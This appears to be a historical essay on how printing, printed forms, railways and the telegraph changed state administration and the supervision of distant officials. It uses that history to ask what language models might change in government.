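# How past information technologies changed government administration, and what that suggests about AI

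## What must a government know in order to govern?

Public administration is the work of carrying out a government's decisions, such as registering births, collecting taxes, paying pensions and issuing permits. Nearly all of it is work on information, and governments have changed their tools for that work several times. Printing gave offices identical copies of laws and blank forms. Railways and the telegraph let a capital hear from its provinces in hours or days instead of weeks. At the end of the nineteenth century, clerks began to count census returns with punched cards, where the position of a hole represents a fact such as a person's age. In the second half of the twentieth century, computers took over the counting and much of the filing. In the 2020s, governments have begun to add large language models, AI systems that learn from text and can read, summarise and write it.

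Historians, economists and political scientists have studied earlier information technologies for decades, and their work is the best available evidence on how governments change when information becomes easier to handle. Whether that evidence applies to AI depends on what officials use information for.

### Offices, rulers and records

A bureaucracy is administration by salaried officials who follow written rules, keep files and answer to superiors. In a modern tax office, for example, two people with the same income should get the same bill, whichever official handles their case. The usual account of bureaucracy comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, whose *Bureaucracy* (1921) listed fixed areas of responsibility, a hierarchy in which higher offices supervise lower ones, written files, trained full-time staff, and general rules that a newcomer can learn. Officials also keep public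 money separate from their own.

Weber contrasted this with patrimonial administration, in which a ruler governs through people he chooses and dismisses for their personal loyalty. A king governs this way when he sends a trusted courtier to settle a quarrel in a distant province, with whatever powers seem right at the time. Weber thought that permanent offices with fixed powers were the exception in history, even in large empires. His list is a model and fits no real office exactly. He counted the late Roman empire and imperial China as bureaucracies with strong patrimonial elements. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, explains that later readers turned the term into a synonym for traditional bureaucracy.

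Weber also argued, in *Economy and Society*, that a lasting bureaucracy needs steady tax revenue to pay salaries, because officials start to live off whatever they can collect when the ruler's payments falter. He called the modern means of communication "pacemakers of bureaucratization" and compared them to the Nile, the natural route without which Egypt's administration could not have become so centralised. He considered good communications a prerequisite, but not decisive alone. He noted that the Persian government ordered telegraph officials to report all events in the provinces to the Shah, over the heads of the local authorities, and gave everyone the right to complain directly by wire. The order is evidence of what the Shah's government wanted from the telegraph, but Weber did not say whether provincial governors behaved any better as a result.

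State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, a definition close to the one in Our World in Data's *State Capacity*. If two governments each set a tax that should raise 20 billion, and one collects 18 billion while the other collects 5 billion, the first has more capacity, whether or not the tax is a good policy.

Legibility is the American political scientist James C. Scott's term for how far a society has standard records that officials can read. He developed the idea in *Seeing Like a State* and summarised it in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). His example is a road between the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. These names work well for locals, but an ambulance dispatcher needs "Route 77"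 because it identifies the road unambiguously.

Surnames have a similar history. In 1427 the government of Florence tried to record the name, age, residence, land and wealth of everyone it ruled. One third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with one fifth in the smaller towns and one tenth in the countryside, so second names became less common roughly as officials did. Scott considers the register a failure, largely because Tuscans understood its purpose and were slow to cooperate.

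Scott argues more broadly that officials record only what they have a use for, and that governing by the record then changes the thing recorded. When France taxed houses by their doors and windows, a fair and easy measure of size, peasants built houses with fewer openings, and Scott holds that their health suffered for more than a century. Eighteenth-century German foresters counted timber but not the fodder, fruit, medicinal bark and other things villagers took from the woods. They then planted forests to suit the count, with a single species in straight rows, and these yielded well for nearly a century before the soil was depleted. Scott chose his cases as warnings, so they do not show how often legibility does harm. Replying to him in the same journal, the economist Brad DeLong warned of the opposite danger, that a state without information about a locality cannot protect the people there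 from local disorder.

### A tax return and its six links

Before a fact changes anything, officials have to record it, send it, sort and count it with others, match it with other records, decide what to do, and enforce the decision.

A nurse who also lets out a flat, for example, reports her wages and rent to the tax office once a year on a tax return. Clerks or machines sort the return under her taxpayer number and add her figures to the totals, which the finance ministry uses to estimate revenue. The office then compares two records of the same person to find disagreements, which is called record matching. The hospital that employs her has told the office what it paid her (third-party reporting), and its figure is £3,000 higher than hers. Someone has to decide whether she forgot a month's pay, cheated, or is right and the hospital is wrong. If she owes more, the office must enforce the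 debt by sending a bill, then a reminder, and finally deducting the money from her wages or taking her to court.

The rent is different because only the nurse has reported it. If she had left it off the form, the return would have passed through every later step unless the office could match it with another source, such as a land register or a tenant's bank records. Matching works only if both records identify the same person beyond doubt. *Going the Last Mile* (2025), an article on state-building in Latin America, adopts the view of Scott and his co-authors that a modern welfare state must first be able to locate each citizen "uniquely and unambiguously". Governments used surnames for this purpose before they had taxpayer numbers.

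Now suppose that matching turns up 5,000 disagreements a week and the staff can settle 800. If each settled case brings in £500 on average, the office recovers £400,000 a week. A computer that matches twice as many returns will turn up 10,000 disagreements, but the office will still recover £400,000, with a longer queue. If the staff could settle twice as many cases, receipts would double. The processing bottleneck is the stage that limits the rest, and speeding up any other stage does not increase the number of cases settled. Improving another stage may still raise the value of those cases. A better matching program, for example, could pick out the 800 cases with the most money at stake.

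Many offices seem to have been in roughly this position. *Data science, artificial intelligence and the third wave of digital era governance* (Dunleavy and Margetts, 2023) describes agencies that reduced each encounter with a citizen to a few fixed entries, discarded the rest, and then held "data mountains" that they could not analyse. The first government computers copied those thin records and processed them in bigger batches, but gave policymakers little more to work with. The paper presents this as a general pattern and does not measure it, so it cannot settle where the bottleneck was in any particular office. Still, it is a reason not to assume that governments have mainly lacked records.

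### The officer in a distant port

Besides knowing about the population, a government's superiors need to know what their own officials are doing, and a government can be good at one and bad at the other. The agency problem is the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when you cannot see what they do. Monitoring cost is what a superior must spend to find out what subordinates are doing.

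Merchants in Britain's North American colonies bribed customs officers to overlook a 1733 duty of sixpence a gallon on French molasses, the raw material of New England rum. The going rate, according to Macmillan's *George Grenville and the Reform Impulse*, was a penny-halfpenny a gallon. On a thousand gallons, the officer gained £6 5s., the merchant saved £18 15s., and the Crown, an ocean away, lost £25. In 1754 Boston merchants imported 40,000 hogsheads (large casks) of molasses and paid duty on 400. Molasses from British islands was exempt, so some of the untaxed casks may have been legal, but the gap is hard to explain without evasion.

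The government in London knew how little its American customs raised, but not which officers were responsible. A royal letter of October 1763, which survives in the Maryland State Archives' *Proceedings of the Council of Maryland, 1761-1769*, told governors that the customs brought in less than a quarter of what they cost to collect, through "neglect, connivence and fraud". Some officers did not live in America. Carl Becker's *The Eve of the Revolution* (1918) describes Grosvenor Bedford, whom the minister Robert Walpole had made customs collector at Philadelphia some twenty-five years earlier, and who lived in London as a dependent of Walpole's son. Bedford's was a patrimonial appointment in a service that had rules and ledgers. The ministry ordered absentees to their posts and told governors to report on the conduct of revenue officers. In August 1764 the secretary of state, Halifax, repeated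 the demand for reports in his *Circular to the Governors in North America & the West India Islands*, and required governors to write even if they had learned nothing.

Nine days later James Cockle, the customs collector at Salem in Massachusetts, received a letter from the customs house on the British island of Anguilla. Since March, ships had landed more than 2,000 hogsheads of molasses at Salem, with papers stating that it came from Anguilla and owed no foreign duty. The letter showed that the papers were forged. Cockle's office had entered every cargo in the King's books, so the recording had worked, at least as far as the forms went, but for up to five months nobody had compared the papers with Anguilla's own records. The Colonial Society of Massachusetts' *John Temple's Complaints, 1764-65* prints what Cockle and his superior, the surveyor general John Temple, each wrote about the affair.

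Cockle told the governor, Francis Bernard, the news within two days but waited a week to tell Temple. He then sued the importers for the value of the goods rather than the unpaid duty. Under the law of 1733, the proceeds of a successful suit were split equally among the person who sued, the governor, and the Crown, whose third was for the use of the province. Cockle settled for £2,500. Temple estimated that the King had lost more than £5,000 in duties. London had just told Bernard, among others, to watch the customs officers, yet he stood to profit from what Cockle had done.

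Cockle had a plausible defence. He wrote that anyone could bring such a suit, so the importers, if warned, might have had a friend sue first on easy terms, and that he had followed the advice of the Crown's lawyer. He admitted offering Temple money but denied that it was a bribe. His clerk, however, swore that Cockle regularly took wine and fruit from ships' masters for ignoring forbidden cargoes, and passed some of it on to Bernard. Temple dismissed Cockle, and London approved. But Temple was hardly neutral. *Legal Papers of John Adams, volume 2* describes his sympathy with the Boston merchants and his open feud with the governor. Ministers had to judge the case from letters by men who each had something to gain, and more letters from the same men would not have helped them much.

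### When a past case supports a prediction

A source of information that the local men did not control would have helped, and the Spanish Crown had found one in Mexico two centuries earlier. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (Garfias and Sellars, 2024) studies a method of refining silver that reached the mines in the 1550s. It used mercury in a known ratio to the silver, and the Crown had a monopoly on mercury. Officials could therefore work out how much silver a district had produced from how much mercury it had bought, without relying on what people there declared. This gave the Crown a check on the intermediaries who ruled the local population.

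Garfias and Sellars then compare changes in government in the mining districts with changes elsewhere over the same years. The mining districts moved faster from rule by largely autonomous local grantees to rule by officials whom the Crown hired and fired, and they later received more post offices. The comparison excludes the effects of changes common to all of Mexico, but it doesn't rule out wealth as an explanation. A new refining method may also make a district richer, and a ruler has more reason to govern a rich district directly, regardless of how much he knows about it.

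To support a prediction about AI, a past case needs a step-by-step account of how the new tool changed what somebody could do, and evidence that the tool caused the change. The Mexican study has both. Causation is hard to show because strong governments both buy new tools and collect more tax. In *No taxation without informational foundation*, vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer address this problem by combining statistics on many countries with detailed histories of Argentina and Chile, and conclude that better information does help states to tax. A comparison like the Mexican one is also possible wherever a technology reached some offices before others, as the railway and the telegraph did with American federal offices.

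The remaining requirement is that the conditions behind the old result still hold, and a general similarity between technologies is not enough to show this. *The history of AI and power in government* (2025), for instance, compares AI to statistics as a means of making societies legible and controllable. The similarity is real, but it doesn't show which step in the process AI would speed up, or whether that step is the slow one.

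AI could let a ministry watch its local offices more closely, because a language model can read every case file where inspectors used to read a sample. The Mexican case gives this prediction only limited support, because local officials write the case files. The Crown could easily monitor distant places without relying on local officials' records, since miners needed the mercury no matter what an official wrote down. A language model reading the customs books at Salem in July 1764 would have found 2,000 hogsheads of molasses properly entered as British, but the books alone would not have shown whether those entries were true.

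## What did printing change in administration?

In 1454 and 1455, printers in Mainz, Johannes Gutenberg's city, produced an indulgence, a letter in which the Church promised the holder remission of punishment for sins, normally in return for a donation. Every copy had the same text and left a blank for the seller to write the buyer's name.

Nobody knows how many indulgences the Mainz printers made. In a chapter of Pettegree's *Broadsheets* (2017), Falk Eisermann reports modern guesses from 5,000 to 20,000. He notes that the figure of 2,000 given by the literary historian Peter Stallybrass belongs to a 1452 plan that may never have reached a press. Later figures are firmer. In 1490 the Styrian town of Vorau registered the sale of 52,936 indulgence letters in seven months. The monastery of Montserrat in Catalonia ordered 18,000 from a Barcelona printer in 1498, found these too few, and had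 him move his workshop to the monastery. The final count was 189,450.

Before printing, scribes could manage a few hundred copies of a document. In 1355, a century before Gutenberg, the papal chancery sent one document to 568 recipients. This matters because administrators printed two kinds of document, which they needed in very different numbers. A government needed one copy of an ordinance, meaning a ruler's published order, for each office or church door, and the ordinance was complete once printed. Blank forms still had to be filled in, so a government needed one for each case. In 1481 and again in 1482, a Nuremberg printer printed the buyer's own name in the gap of an indulgence, making a form that nobody else could use.

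### Orders in identical copies

Most early official print runs were small enough for scribes to copy by hand, but printing them saved money and time. Basel paid four florins in 1483 for 370 copies of an imperial decree. Nuremberg ordered 400 copies of its 1487 rules on firefighting, guard duty and tavern hours. Jan van Hout, the town secretary of Leiden, set up a press in the town hall in 1577 and estimated that it saved nine-tenths of the cost of copying forms and ordinances by hand. He was judging his own project, but a large saving is plausible.

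Not every government took up printing, even though copies were cheap. *Government Use of Print* (Limbach 2021) compares two territories of the Holy Roman Empire in the sixteenth century. The dukes of one, Württemberg, ordered several hundred copies of individual decrees and sent them to officials across the duchy. They also reissued their general code of ordinances five times before 1600, enlarging it each time. Yet official jobs in Württemberg, though quick and safe, were too small to keep a printer in business, and larger workshops elsewhere sometimes put more profitable orders ahead of the duke's.

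Cologne had more than a hundred printing houses in roughly the first 140 years of the trade, but its council hardly needed them. Until the 1560s, town criers, public meetings and the guilds that elected the council carried its orders to the citizens. The council turned to printed notices after refugees arrived from the Netherlands and a conflict with the archbishop threatened to become a war. Cologne's government therefore began printing later than the government with few presses, which is hard to explain if the technology was the main cause.

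In her review of Limbach's book (2022), Christine Vogel cautions that the cathedral chapter, the archbishop and the religious orders were also authorities in Catholic Cologne, and that they gave printers a great deal of work. A count of the council's publications therefore understates how much the city's rulers used print.

The Dutch Republic took the use of print in administration further than any other state. Pettegree and der Weduwen (2020), in *Forms, Handbills and Affixed Posters*, estimate that its many authorities issued at least 95,000 different printed notices in the seventeenth century. In 1669 the States General, the assembly of the provinces, told its new printer to print every document that had to circulate in more than four copies. Haarlem employed an official bill-poster, who reported to the town hall twice a day for notices and pasted them on churches, city gates and street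 corners.

An office with the printed text of a rule could look it up instead of relying on memory or a poor copy. But a print run is evidence only that an order went out. In 1492 the Emperor Friedrich III printed a directive telling the knights of the Kraichgau, in south-west Germany, to prepare for a campaign. One of them, Hans Hoffwart, refused to take his copy from the messenger. Another also refused, and the messenger stuck the copy to the gate.

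### Blanks for taxes, travel and marriage

Forms required much larger orders. In 1632 the Admiralty of Zeeland, which ran that province's naval affairs, paid the Moulert family of Middelburg 852 gulden for 47,500 sheets of blank passports. Each sheet probably held six or eight passports, so the Admiralty received between 285,000 and 380,000 of them. Each passport cost less than one penning, a 320th of a gulden. The order cost almost as much as a local minister earned in two years.

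Dutch towns had printed blank forms for beggars' licences, property valuations, marriage registrations and bread prices. Tax collectors used them too. The provinces auctioned the right to collect each excise, and the buyer, called a tax farmer, had to give each taxpayer a slip as proof of payment. From 1674 Holland required the slips to be printed. The slip was a small check on a collector whom the government could not watch, because the taxpayer also held a record of the payment.

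England took the same course during its civil wars. By 1649 the new excise required weekly accounts on printed forms, and accounts in one layout are easier to add up and compare. The hearth tax, a charge on fireplaces, brought more forms from 1666. The Church used printed forms too. In 1664 the diocese of Chester issued its first printed marriage bonds, in which a couple's sureties promised money if the marriage proved unlawful, and by 1667 the wording was broadly standard. In April 1673, weeks after Parliament required office-holders to take communion in the Church of England, a London stationer registered a blank certificate to show that they had done so.

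### John Coles's form no. 18

The best-documented English forms concern the poor. Naomi Tadmor's *The Settlement of the Poor and the Rise of the Form* (2017) examines those used in Sussex and Lancashire. Everyone in England had a "settlement", a parish to which they legally belonged and which had to support them if they became destitute. An act of 1662 allowed magistrates to send newcomers back to that parish if they seemed likely to need support. A labourer who found work six miles away could lose it because his new neighbours feared having to support him.

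One remedy was for the migrant to offer security. When William Purchase of Southampton moved to Hastings with his family in 1675, two sureties and four other people signed a bond that guaranteed the town £100 against any cost. Few labourers had friends with that much money. In 1697 Parliament provided a cheaper protection. If the home parish certified that it accepted a family as its own, the new parish could not remove them unless they needed relief.

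On 27 May 1762 James Carr, a farm worker, obtained such a certificate for his move from Scarisbrick to neighbouring Aughton in Lancashire. That spring James and Susanna Trimby and their four children obtained one in Lewes, 264 miles away, to move between parishes in the town. Both certificates used the same form, no. 18 from the catalogue of John Coles, a stationer at 21 Fleet Street in London.

The sheet measured about 40 by 26 centimetres, with the royal arms at the top. The text opened "We the Church Wardens and Overseers of the Poor", and somebody had to complete it in this order:

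1. The writer, often a local tradesman or clergyman, filled in the home parish, its officers, and the members of the family.
2. The churchwardens and overseers signed and sealed on the right. In doing so they acknowledged the family as "legally settled" in their parish and accepted the duty to support them.
3. Witnesses signed on the left. From 1730 one of them had to carry the sheet to the magistrates and swear that he had seen the officers sign.
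4. Two magistrates signed a separate block of text at the bottom to "allow" the certificate.
5. The receiving parish folded the wide left margin over the sheet, wrote the names on the outside, and put it in the parish chest.

Even a simple case needed six to eight signatures. In return, the Carrs could live and work in Aughton without fear of removal on mere suspicion, but they did not become full members of the parish. "Certificate persons", as contemporaries called them, were unlikely to vote or have a say in parish business.

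Filed certificates could still be useful decades later. In 1766 a woman with six children needed help in Heathfield, Sussex. The overseers searched the certificates and found her husband named as a child on his father's, from 1729 or 1730, so they gave her relief without anyone in office needing to remember the family.

### From a promise to a category

Officers could explain a family's move in a handwritten certificate. In 1740 the officers of Longton in Lancashire wrote that Thomas Blackhurst had "urgent reasons" for moving, and promised to take his family back and provide for them. Other early certificates were letters that began "Gentlemen" and never used the word settlement. The printed Form no. 18 had no space for reasons. Officers used it to record who the family were and where they belonged. An act of 1691 had already listed the ways a person could belong, including a full year's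 service while unmarried, an apprenticeship, and payment of parish taxes.

Coles applied the same method to the rest of the poor law. By about 1750 his catalogue had 62 numbered blank forms for magistrates and their clerks. Form no. 13 was a warrant to remove somebody to their last place of settlement, no. 15 was a pass for moving vagrants from county to county, and no. 38 was a summons to answer a complaint. Later the port of Rye had its own "Bastard no. 3" for deciding where an illegitimate child belonged. A magistrate with such a set no longer had to work out what kind of document a case called for, but he had to choose one of the printed forms even if none fitted the case well.

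The printed forms fixed the wording of officials' decisions, but not always how they reached them. Parishes could refuse a certificate. In East Hoathly in Sussex, the parish meeting had to agree before the overseer wrote one, and in Cumberland, the Quaker farmer Isaac Fletcher recorded in his diary a discussion that ended without agreement. Who paid also varied, as East Hoathly sometimes covered the cost of four shillings itself and sometimes charged it to the migrant.

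Exact categories did not end disputes either. Parishes' spending on litigation with one another rose from about £35,000 in 1776 to £287,000 in 1815. Prices and population also rose in those years, but a precise definition of who belonged to a parish gave each one specific grounds to challenge its neighbour's claims.

### Handwriting, private sellers and unpaid officers

Parishes could produce settlement documents without printing. Of 64 settlement documents in Great Harwood, Lancashire, between 1699 and 1759, all but four were handwritten. Wadhurst in Sussex used printed certificates for a time but mostly returned to handwriting from the 1760s. In the eighteenth century a "form" meant a set form of words, whether handwritten or printed, and Tadmor found that scribes soon copied the layout of the printed sheets. Some holders may have trusted handwriting more, since a certificate was a personal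 promise by known men.

Printing did little to reduce the cost of a certificate, because most of the money went on signatures and travel. A printed certificate from Pontefract cost a penny in 1728. When Thomas Fisher, a Lancashire wheelwright, received a handwritten one in 1747, the officer charged him a shilling for writing it, four shillings for "the assigning", and one shilling and sixpence for a journey to Preston to have it sworn. The total was 6s. 6d. before extras, and a printed sheet would have saved Fisher at most elevenpence, about a seventh. Signing and travel were also the slowest part of the work, and printing did little to change them.

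Officials bought printed forms mainly where exact wording protected them, as it did with removal orders. A parish that received an unwanted family could challenge the order in court, and the order might fail because of a wrong word. In Blackburn, nearly all the removal orders after 1727 were printed, while nearly all the certificates were handwritten.

Local officials bought printed forms from private businesses. Central government passed the laws, but Tadmor found no evidence that it coordinated the stationers who designed the forms. The Licensing Act, which had controlled printing, lapsed in 1695, two years before the certificate law, and London stationers competed for the new market. The stationer Coles updated his forms when statutes changed and advertised them in newspapers. After Richard Burn published a successful manual for magistrates in 1755, Coles stamped forms with the initials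 "R. B.", which one Lincolnshire magistrate crossed out. The wording of these forms did not always follow Burn's. Provincial printers copied Coles's forms, including the flowers around the tails of the lion and the unicorn. Coles became rich, and in 1762 he was master of the Stationers' Company, the trade's guild.

Most of the men who completed his forms were not clerks and had no salary. Parishes chose their overseers each year from local householders, and the East Hoathly overseer, a shopkeeper, spent all or part of at least 108 days on parish business in 1757. Parishes had the rules and files that Weber described, but not the trained, full-time staff.

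Central government also saw little of this administration. The certificates stayed in parish chests or with the families, so the next parish could use them to identify migrants but the Treasury could not. That began to change late in the period, as the state took up printed forms, a method that shopkeepers and stationers had worked out. In 1762 Parliament attached two model forms to an act on pauper children. In 1776 it made parish officers report their spending on a printed questionnaire, and central government collated the answers. An act of 1782 on poor relief came with fifteen forms.

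In Russia, the state and the Church controlled nearly all the presses. Peter the Great's poll-tax rules of 1724 required peasants who left their district for work to carry a pass, and soon after his death the government began issuing these passes on printed forms.

### Did print make government grow?

Printed forms and paperwork grew together, but in Lancashire's courts the number of settlement cases rose before print was much used. The county's magistrates heard 37 cases in 1666, 62 in 1694 and 122 in 1700. Tadmor picked these years more or less at random, so the trend is approximate. The bundles of papers from the same courts for 1715 to early 1717 contain almost nothing printed, apart from a piece of a newspaper. Blackburn issued or received 134 certificates by 1750, and the great majority were handwritten. The growth followed the acts of 1662, 1691 and 1697.

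War also contributed to the use of printing elsewhere. England's printed excise accounts were for a tax that Parliament introduced in 1643 to fund its war against the king. Holland's rule on printed tax slips was part of a package of duties to pay for war with France, and the threat of war helped persuade Cologne's council to use print.

But the press also produced documents that officials would not otherwise have written. No admiralty would have paid scribes for 300,000 passports. Stationers also created some of the demand for forms, because an overseer who could buy one for every eventuality had a reason to use it. Tadmor concludes that law and the market together drove a step-change in English bureaucracy, although she thinks the effect of print as such was not radical. *Print and Power in Early Modern Europe (1500–1800)* (Lamal, Cumby and Helmers, 2021) reaches a compatible conclusion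 from eighteen studies, that print did much to strengthen existing structures of power.

Most likely, law and war created the work, and print made it cheap to do that work the same way in thousands of places. None of these studies has a comparison like the Mexican one, so we don't know how much print itself contributed.

### The same presses in other hands

Cities used print in these ways too. In 1486 Regensburg gave up its direct allegiance to the emperor and put itself under the dukes of Bavaria. The architect of its cathedral printed 600 copies of a broadsheet defending the decision, and the city sent messengers across the empire with them. The emperor, Friedrich III, responded in 1491 by ordering the council of Nuremberg to print his ban on Regensburg and post it in the city.

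The Church fared worse. Its indulgence campaigns had given printers some of their best business, and in 1517 Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences in his Ninety-Five Theses. The first edition is lost, but it was probably a single printed sheet, like the indulgences. Printers in Leipzig and Nuremberg published their own single-sheet editions, and a printer in Basel published the theses as a pamphlet.

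Anyone with a press could answer an ordinance with a rival proclamation, but a blank settlement certificate had no value until the right officers signed it and another parish agreed to honour it. Tadmor found very few forged settlement certificates. Passes for conveying vagrants attracted more fraud. Magistrates' papers from Middlesex in 1722 record constables forging passes and claiming false sums for the journeys.

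## Did railways and the telegraph give capitals control over distant officials?

Printed forms fixed the words officials had to use, but central governments still had to send someone to check whether the forms had been filled in honestly. In the United States, this was slow for much of the nineteenth century. Inspectors from the Land Office, which handled federal land on the frontier, typically visited each local branch once a year. In 1851 the Treasury appointed eight appraisers to inspect the customs houses. In the median district, an appraiser needed about 148 hours of non-stop travel to visit every office and report back to Washington. In the two most remote districts, he needed 440 hours.

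These estimates come from *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* (Mastrorocco and Teso, 2026), a study of how the federal government changed as such journeys became shorter. At first, department heads coped with distance by choosing men they trusted. In 1837 the First Comptroller, a senior Treasury official, wrote that the only reliable safeguard against embezzlement lay "in the heart and conscience of the individual" who handled the money. Hiring in the customs service still depended largely on personal and political ties. The novelist Nathaniel Hawthorne, who became surveyor of customs at Salem in 1846, asked the Treasury to replace two inspectors he thought incompetent with two capable men who were also "firm friends of the administration".

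Hiring by trust limited how far the government could grow. Teso said in Kellogg Insight's *How the Railroad Laid the Tracks for Modern Government* (2024) that an employer can find one trusted employee through friends, but that finding fifty is harder. The practice also removed experienced staff whenever the presidency changed parties. In 1861, 72 per cent of the employees listed two years earlier had gone, although the Civil War must explain some of those departures. Trusted officials were also sometimes corrupt. Between 1829 and 1838 the customs collector at New York, who was much closer to Washington than the frontier offices were, took an estimated $1 million or more through embezzlement and bribes.

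### Two counties in Ohio

From 1817 the federal government published a register of its employees every two years, listing each person's job, workplace, pay and place of birth. Mastrorocco and Teso digitised the 15,801 pages published up to 1905 and followed 304,441 people through them. They left out soldiers, judges, navy yards and the Post Office, which had a very large staff and less detailed entries. The study therefore measures the reach of officials such as tax collectors and land agents, and a county with only a post office counts as having no federal office.

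By this count, the federal government had 917 employees in 1817, 5,856 in 1859 and 79,835 in 1905. The share of counties with at least one federal employee stayed at about 15 per cent until 1859, then rose to about 60 per cent by 1905. Mastrorocco and Teso also estimated the fastest journey between Washington and every county by stagecoach, boat and train in each decade, and asked whether federal offices appeared where the journey had shortened.

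A simple comparison would mislead, because railways also bring trade, which gives a government more to tax. Mastrorocco and Teso therefore controlled for the railway track inside each county, to isolate the effect of lines built elsewhere. They also controlled for market access, a measure of how cheaply a county could trade with the rest of the country. Adams and Medina counties in Ohio illustrate the differences that remain. Neither gained any track of its own between 1840 and 1860, and more distant lines improved their market access by almost exactly the same amount. But in the 1840s the journey to Washington became 20 per cent shorter from Medina and only 4 per cent shorter from Adams, while in the 1850s it became 33 per cent shorter from Medina and 48 per cent shorter from Adams. If federal offices followed these differences in travel, trade would be an unlikely reason.

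Third, Mastrorocco and Teso checked whether the effect was specific to Washington, since a quick route to any large city might help a county to grow. They repeated the test with New York, Boston, Philadelphia, New Orleans, Chicago, San Francisco, St Louis and Cincinnati. A shorter journey to Washington affected whether a county had a federal office, but a shorter journey to these other cities did not.

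Controlling for track and market access cut the estimated effect of travel time by about half, so trade explained much of the raw pattern. The remaining effect was large, and it hardly changed when Mastrorocco and Teso also controlled for population, manufacturing, immigration, Civil War damage and natural resources. When travel time to Washington fell by somewhat more than half, the chance that a county had a federal office rose by about 10 percentage points, compared with an average of 31 per cent over the period.

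The estimates imply that if travel times had stayed as they were in 1820, the share of counties with a federal office would have been 7.3 points lower in 1860 and 14.5 points lower in 1900. The 1900 difference equals 404 counties, or about a quarter of those that had an office. It is roughly a third of the rise since 1859, so most of the rise would be due to other causes, such as Civil War debts and economic growth.

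### Tax collectors, cousins and Southerners

An office might open where a railway arrived for reasons unrelated to supervision, so Mastrorocco and Teso looked for effects that closer supervision should have. The table gives their estimates of what changed when a county's travel time to Washington fell by somewhat more than half.

| Feature of the county | Average | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
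| Has any federal office | 31% | up 10 points |
| Has a federal tax bureau | 20% | up 22 points |
| Has a War or Navy department office | 6% | no clear change |
| Has an Interior department office | 7% | no clear change |
| Has at least one local manager, for a given number of staff | 32% | up 12 points |
| Managers and clerks who leave within two years | 61% | down 10 points |
| Staff born in the South, from 1861 | 26% | up 14 points |

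The tax bureaus matter most here. Customs and excise officers decided what a cargo or a barrel of liquor was worth, and Washington could hardly check their valuations from a distance. The War, Navy and Interior departments did work that was easier to observe, and their offices did not spread in the same way. Shorter journeys to Washington were also associated with more managers and clerks, but not with more labourers and other manual staff, whom the government often paid by the day, by the inspection or by the drill hole. The result for clerks is the least certain, because the data cannot rule out that the journey to New York affected their numbers as much as the journey to Washington.

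Managers and clerks, but not other staff, also kept their jobs longer in better-connected counties, as one would expect if a new administration could check on its predecessor's appointees instead of replacing them. Relatives seem to have worked together less often in these counties. On average, about 4 per cent of staff shared a surname with a colleague in the same office, and that share roughly doubled where the journey was longer. A shared surname is a rough sign of kinship, and Mastrorocco and Teso treat this result as suggestive.

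Their most inventive test concerns Southerners, whom the federal government had particular reason to distrust after the Civil War. The number of federal employees born in the former Confederate states fell far behind the number born elsewhere, relative to population, and the gap lasted for decades. The gap was smaller in counties that Washington could reach quickly. Before the war, travel time had no such connection with the share of Southern-born staff.

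All this evidence is indirect, because the registers do not record who was inspected, who stole, or why anybody left. Shorter journeys also made it easier for a county's politicians to go to Washington and ask for an office with well-paid posts. That could explain the new offices and managers, but not why staff stayed longer or why Southerners found work more easily only after the war. Closer supervision explains more of the results than any single rival explanation.

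### Should the capital decide, or the man on the spot?

Economists have two theories of why a capital opens more offices when it can reach them easily, and the theories differ on who then makes the decisions.

Suppose a port has 100 difficult cargoes a year, and waiting for a ruling from Washington costs $20 in delay for each, or $2,000 in all. A local manager with power to decide would save that money, but if nobody watched him he would take $3,000 in bribes, so Washington keeps the decisions and accepts the delay. If a railway then lets inspectors visit often enough to cut the bribes to $500, giving him the power becomes worthwhile. In this theory, distance hides misconduct, so easier supervision leads to more delegation.

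Now suppose that the manager is honest, earns $1,500 a year, and is valuable because he knows the answers. He is worth employing because he saves $2,000 in delays. Then the telegraph cuts the cost of asking Washington to $5 a question. The port can send all 100 questions to the experts there for $500, so the manager is no longer worth his salary. In this case distance mattered only because it kept hard questions from the people who could answer them, so cheaper communication moves decisions to the centre. Luis Garicano set out a theory of this kind in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), and Bloom, Garicano and colleagues developed it in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014).

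Both theories predict more federal offices, but they differ on the number of local managers. Among counties with the same number of federal staff, those with shorter travel times to Washington were more likely to have a manager. This fits the theory that officials hide misconduct and contradicts the theory that they only lack knowledge. Mastrorocco and Teso do not rule out that experts in Washington also became easier to consult, but their result means that supervision had the stronger effect in the government and century they studied.

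The published paper draws these conclusions from railways alone. An earlier draft, *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* (Mastrorocco and Teso, 2023), also tested the telegraph, using the years from 1844 to 1852, when it reached some counties before others. New telegraph stations made no difference to whether a county had a federal office. Where an office already existed, each additional place with a telegraph was associated with about 8 per cent more clerks, a slightly higher chance of a local manager, and a turnover rate 4.6 points lower. Mastrorocco and Teso call these results only suggestive. That caution is justified because a telegraph office connected a town to Washington and to every other town on the network at the same speed, so the study could not separate the effects of supervision from those of business, as the railway comparison did.

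A simpler reason may explain why the telegraph gave capitals less control over distant officials than railways did. An inspector could take a train and count the casks himself, whereas a telegram contained only what someone at the other end chose to send.

### Six hours from Bombay

The British empire relied on telegrams more than any other government of the time, and its officials were much further from their capital than any American customs collector. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Headrick, 2010) reports how long messages took between Britain and India.

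| Route | Time in one direction |
|---|---|
| Sailing ship around Africa, until the 1830s | 4 to 6 months |
| Steamer to Suez, then overland and by sea, 1830 | 59 days |
| Steamships, late 1850s | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Telegraph through the Ottoman Empire, 1865 | over 6 days on average |
| Telegraph through Russia and Persia, 1860s | over 17 days on average |
| British submarine cable, 1870 | 6 hours |
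| The same route, end of the century | 1 to 2 hours |

Lines within India came earlier. The governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, began the main network in 1853, and a year later he wrote that messages between Calcutta and Bombay that once took a month now took less than a day. In 1857 Indian soldiers and civilians rose against British rule. Only the trunk lines were ready, but the correspondent of *The Times* thought the commander-in-chief's force would have been half as effective without them, and one official later said the telegraph had saved India. Both men were on the winning side, and Headrick gives another large reason for the British victory, that the rising did not spread beyond the north. Commanders also used the telegraph in 1857 to learn where to send troops, which is different from London using it to find out whether a district collector was honest.

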